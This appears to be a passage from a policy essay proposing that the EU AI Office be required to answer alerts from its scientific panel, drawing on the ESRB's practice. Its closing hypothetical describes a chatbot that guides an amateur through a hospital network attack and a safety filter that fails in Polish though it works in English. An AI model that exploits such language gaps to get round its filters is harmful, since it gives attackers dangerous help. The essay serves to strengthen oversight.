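A duty to answer matters most when the recipient disagrees with a warning or has not paid attention to it. Authorities that agree may respond without one. Nobody had to answer the ESRB's warning about AI, but the three ESAs, which agreed with it, issued a press release in support, according to *ESRB*, a news item from the law firm CMS. The Central Bank of Cyprus also agreed. Within two days of publication, it had promised to monitor the risk and told financial firms that it expected stronger defences, according to Cyprus Mail's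 *CBC urges stronger cyber resilience amid AI risks* (2026).

The arguments for a duty to give reasons are stronger, because the AI Office already gives reasons when it refuses less important requests. The Commission could add the duty to its own implementing regulation without amending the AI Act. To help settle the matter, the AI Office could run a trial in which it gives reasons for the first ten alerts it closes and records how long each answer takes. The answers are useful if the panel then drops weak alerts or returns with better evidence, but not if all ten contain the same stock sentence.

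### A deadline set in the measure

The ESRB chooses a deadline to suit each recommendation. The panel could do the same, since some alerts are more urgent than others. If people are using a model on the market to attack hospitals, two weeks is a long time to wait for a response. But the AI Office could reasonably take two months to check an alert if the panel only thinks that a model meets the criteria for stricter regulation.

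But if the panel set the deadlines, 60 outside experts would partly control the AI Office's timetable without knowing what else its staff had to do. Two weeks is also very short by the ESRB's standards. Even its unusually urgent stablecoin recommendation gave the Commission about three months to act on the first request.

A deadline would be more useful after those two weeks. The implementing regulation sets no date by which the AI Office must tell the whole panel what an investigation found, and the three members who advise on a measure must keep what they learn confidential. In its alert, the panel could propose a date for a short report on the result.

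The AI Office could use its log to check whether the present limit for the initial decision works. The log should record when each alert arrived, when officials asked for more information and when they decided. If repeated questions stretch a two-week decision to three months, a limit on the number of questions would help more than a deadline chosen by the panel.

### The experts' own judgement of the answer

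If nobody judges the AI Office's response, an answer such as "the evidence does not justify a measure" might satisfy the duty to act or explain. The ESRB avoids this by letting its General Board decide whether an explanation is adequate. The panel is well qualified to do the same on technical questions. If the AI Office objected that an alert relied on an outdated version of a model, panel members could repeat the test on the current one.

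The panel would be judging a response to its own criticism, which could bias its assessment. The ESRB also assesses responses to its own recommendations, but its handbook includes rules to keep the grading fair. The panel would need a similar safeguard, such as having members who did not write the alert make the first assessment.

Confidential evidence is harder to deal with. The AI Office might close an alert because of a company's internal test results. Even if three panel members could see those results, the other 57 would have to vote without being able to check whether the explanation was true, though they could still judge whether it addressed the alert.

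Unlike Article 17 of the ESRB's regulation, a new rule should use the same standard for writing an answer and for judging it.

With these safeguards, a non-binding opinion from the panel would be worth having. The Commission could check whether the panel judges fairly by showing outside specialists a sample of alerts and answers without telling them how the panel voted. If the specialists often thought that answers the panel had rejected were adequate, someone else should judge the answers.

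### A report when the answer is inadequate

When the ESRB rejects an explanation, it informs Parliament and the Council. The natural counterparts for AI are Parliament and the AI Board.

Parliament has more influence over the Commission than over a national bank supervisor. The AI Office is part of the Commission, which must answer questions from members of Parliament under Article 230 TFEU. National authorities on the AI Board could also use the information. If the model were part of a product that the AI Office supervises, they could ask the AI Office to examine it, and the AI Office would have to explain a refusal.

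Each additional recipient makes a leak more likely. An alert might describe a weakness that the company has not yet fixed, and attackers would pay for that information. The notice could leave out the technical details and give only the type of risk, the date, and the panel's finding that the AI Office's reasons were inadequate.

The ESRB's experience is not encouraging, since even the Swedish supervisor's "non-compliant" grade led to no known hearing in Parliament. Only the institutions have records of how many of the ESRB's confidential notices led the Council or Parliament to ask questions, and how many addressees then changed course. If the notices seldom had any effect, the panel should not expect much from this feature. Even so, a one-page notice would take little work, and the AI Board needs to know about an alert before it can ask about it.

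### Different majorities for different measures

The ESRB normally needs fewer votes for a warning than for a recommendation, whereas the panel can issue only alerts, which always need 31 votes. The European Commission justified this majority in the recitals to its implementing regulation, citing the possible implications of an alert for the provider.

A milder notice with a lower threshold would help specialists in the minority. The panel's first projects concern model evaluations, cyber risk, manipulation and social harms, loss of control, and chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear risks. Probably fewer than 31 of the 60 members specialise in any one of these. An alert about biological weapons will therefore need support from members who mostly work on something else. Twenty votes might be a sensible threshold for this notice, because a third of the members can already authorise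 a request for company information.

However, twenty worried experts can already talk to the AI Office informally, as the panel did before the Commission questioned OpenAI and Anthropic. Formal notices could take up the evaluation unit's time and make a full alert seem less urgent. Cautious members might also support only the milder notice even when the evidence justified a full alert.

The ESRB's rules could instead be a reason to set a higher threshold for alerts. If the AI Office had to answer each alert, alerts would resemble ESRB recommendations, which need two-thirds of the votes cast, or 40 votes if all 60 members voted. The Future of Life Institute opposed a qualified majority in 2024 because an alert does not automatically place a model in the strictest category and because a higher threshold could cause deadlock. Its argument would still apply if the AI Office had to reply in writing.

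The threshold should stay at 31 until there is evidence that it causes problems. The panel could record every draft alert that fails with 20 to 30 votes, then check what happened with the model. If several of those drafts turned out to be right, the panel would have a good case for adding a milder notice. It should then calculate both thresholds from the same total to avoid the ESRB's problem with abstentions.

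### A separate vote on publication

The ESRB votes separately on publication, so a member can support a measure without agreeing to make it public. This would suit the panel well, because an expert might be convinced that a model is dangerous but worry that a public alert would advertise the danger. If one vote decided both issuing the alert and publishing it, that expert might vote against the alert.

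The two-thirds majority for publication is less worth copying. If all 60 members voted, 21 could keep an alert secret even if the AI Office had ignored it. Critics of the ESRB have complained that publication is too difficult, and publicity may be the panel's only means of pressure. A simple majority would be enough, provided the company received advance notice, as the ESRB's addressees do.

The Future of Life Institute's solution was to publish alerts without any information that would identify the model or its provider. This would work for ordinary models but perhaps not for the most capable ones. The ESRB's report on frontier models found only two publicly announced examples. If an alert described a capability that only two models had, leaving out the names would hide very little.

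The panel could easily test this by removing the identifying details from an old or invented alert and asking people who follow the field to name the model. If most of them could, delaying publication until the company had fixed the problem would be better than relying on removing names.

### The right to publish a reply

An authority that the ESRB criticises in public may publish its own views. For AI alerts, this right would matter more to the company than to the AI Office, which can use the Commission's press service. A company may know that the panel tested the wrong version, or that an update removed the reported danger. The online interface for alerts already lets the panel correct, modify or withdraw them, so a convincing reply could lead to a correction.

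If the panel's alerts became public, the Commission could be required to publish a company's short reply next to the alert, so that readers see both. The ESRB's regulation does not require this. Companies can already issue press releases, so the rule would be useful only for putting the reply beside the alert. The reply would need to be short because a large company could answer a five-page alert with a hundred pages that few people would read. The number of replies that lead the panel to correct a factual error would show whether the rule was worthwhile.

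### What not to copy unchanged

**Addressees with a vote.** Many of the ESRB's addressees sit on its General Board, which helps the board avoid impractical requests but makes its independence doubtful. Giving AI Office officials a vote on alerts would be worse, because the AI Office would be the only addressee and would help decide whether to criticise itself. The panel could hear the AI Office's views without giving it a vote, much as the General Board can invite an addressee to present its case.

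The AI rules already allow a milder version of this conflict. The Commission may appoint a panel member to evaluate a model on its behalf. It must then check whether the appointment affects the expert's existing tasks on the panel, but the regulation does not mention votes. If the AI Office closed an alert because of that expert's evaluation and the panel then judged the Office's answer, the expert could vote on a decision based on their own work. The panel's rules of procedure could require such a member to abstain.

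**Advice only on request.** Under the European Union's consolidated text, the ESRB's scientific committee gives advice when the Chair or the General Board asks for it. A body that waits for requests depends on someone else noticing the problem, though its advice isn't necessarily late. The committee published a report on AI and systemic risk in December 2025 (ESRB, *Advisory Scientific Committee publishes report on artificial intelligence and systemic risk*, 2025), more than six months before the General Board's warning about AI.

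The panel's experts can start an alert whenever they like, and they should keep that right even if the AI Office gains a duty to answer. In practice, the AI Office still strongly influences their agenda. At the November meeting it presented its priorities, and members could suggest other topics "for discussion with the AI Office". Since experts apparently receive no fee for alerts they start themselves, requested work may crowd out those alerts.

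The ESRB's General Board meets quarterly. It rated cyber risk "elevated" in March 2026 and "severe" in June. It adopted its warning on 25 June, and the ESRB published it on 7 July. This was fast for the ESRB, but an AI developer can release a new model, or change one already in use, between meetings.

The panel can vote at any time, but it has not yet shown that it is faster than the ESRB's General Board. Stan had reported OpenAI's hack of Hugging Face by 28 July, and the panel held its special meeting on loss of control on 9 October, more than ten weeks later. The panel held two regular meetings in its first six months, about the same pace as the General Board. A quarterly review would suit trends across many models, which alerts cover badly. For a single dangerous model, the panel should be ready to vote in writing within days.

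### One alert under both designs

Suppose five panel members find that a chatbot on sale in the EU can guide an amateur through an attack on a hospital's computer network. They repeat the test, write up the results and ask the full 60-member panel to vote on an alert. Thirty-one members vote for it, 20 vote against and nine do not vote. The panel sends the alert to the AI Office on day 0.

**Under the present rules.** The AI Office evaluates the alert, asks no questions and closes it on day 14 without giving reasons. The panel sees that the alert is closed but can only guess why. There are several possibilities, and each would call for a different response:

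- The AI Office thinks the test was flawed, so the experts should improve it.
- The company says it has fixed the problem, so they should test the model again.
- The AI Office believes the AI Act does not cover the case, so they need legal advice or a change in the law.
- Nobody had time to examine the evidence properly, so they should ask the AI Office to look again.

The panel may send another alert, but it needs 31 votes again. If one supporter decides that the AI Office must have had a good reason, and nobody else changes their mind, the second alert fails. The AI Board may never learn about the first alert.

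**With a duty to act or explain**, the AI Office again closes the alert on day 14 after the same vote, but this time it has to write to the panel. It explains that the company has added a filter that blocks requests for help with attacking hospitals.

The experts test the filter and find that it works in English but not in Polish. On day 24 the panel votes that the explanation is inadequate and sends a short confidential notice to Parliament and the AI Board. A national authority asks the AI Office whether it tested the filter in other languages. The AI Office and the member states now know that the filter fails in Polish, but the AI Office can still refuse to reopen the case, and the chatbot remains on sale while it decides.

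The answer could also have satisfied the panel. If the filter had worked in every language, the experts would have dropped the matter, and the AI Office would have avoided a second alert by writing one letter.

The AI Office might instead reply that confidential company tests show no danger. Most panel members could not read those tests, so they would have to trust the AI Office or reject an answer that might be correct. They would learn from the explanation what evidence they were missing, but the duty to explain would not give them access to it.

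The result would also depend on speed. The ESRB published its assessment of the margin-call replies a year after the main deadline. If the panel took as long to judge the AI Office's letter, the company might already have replaced the model.
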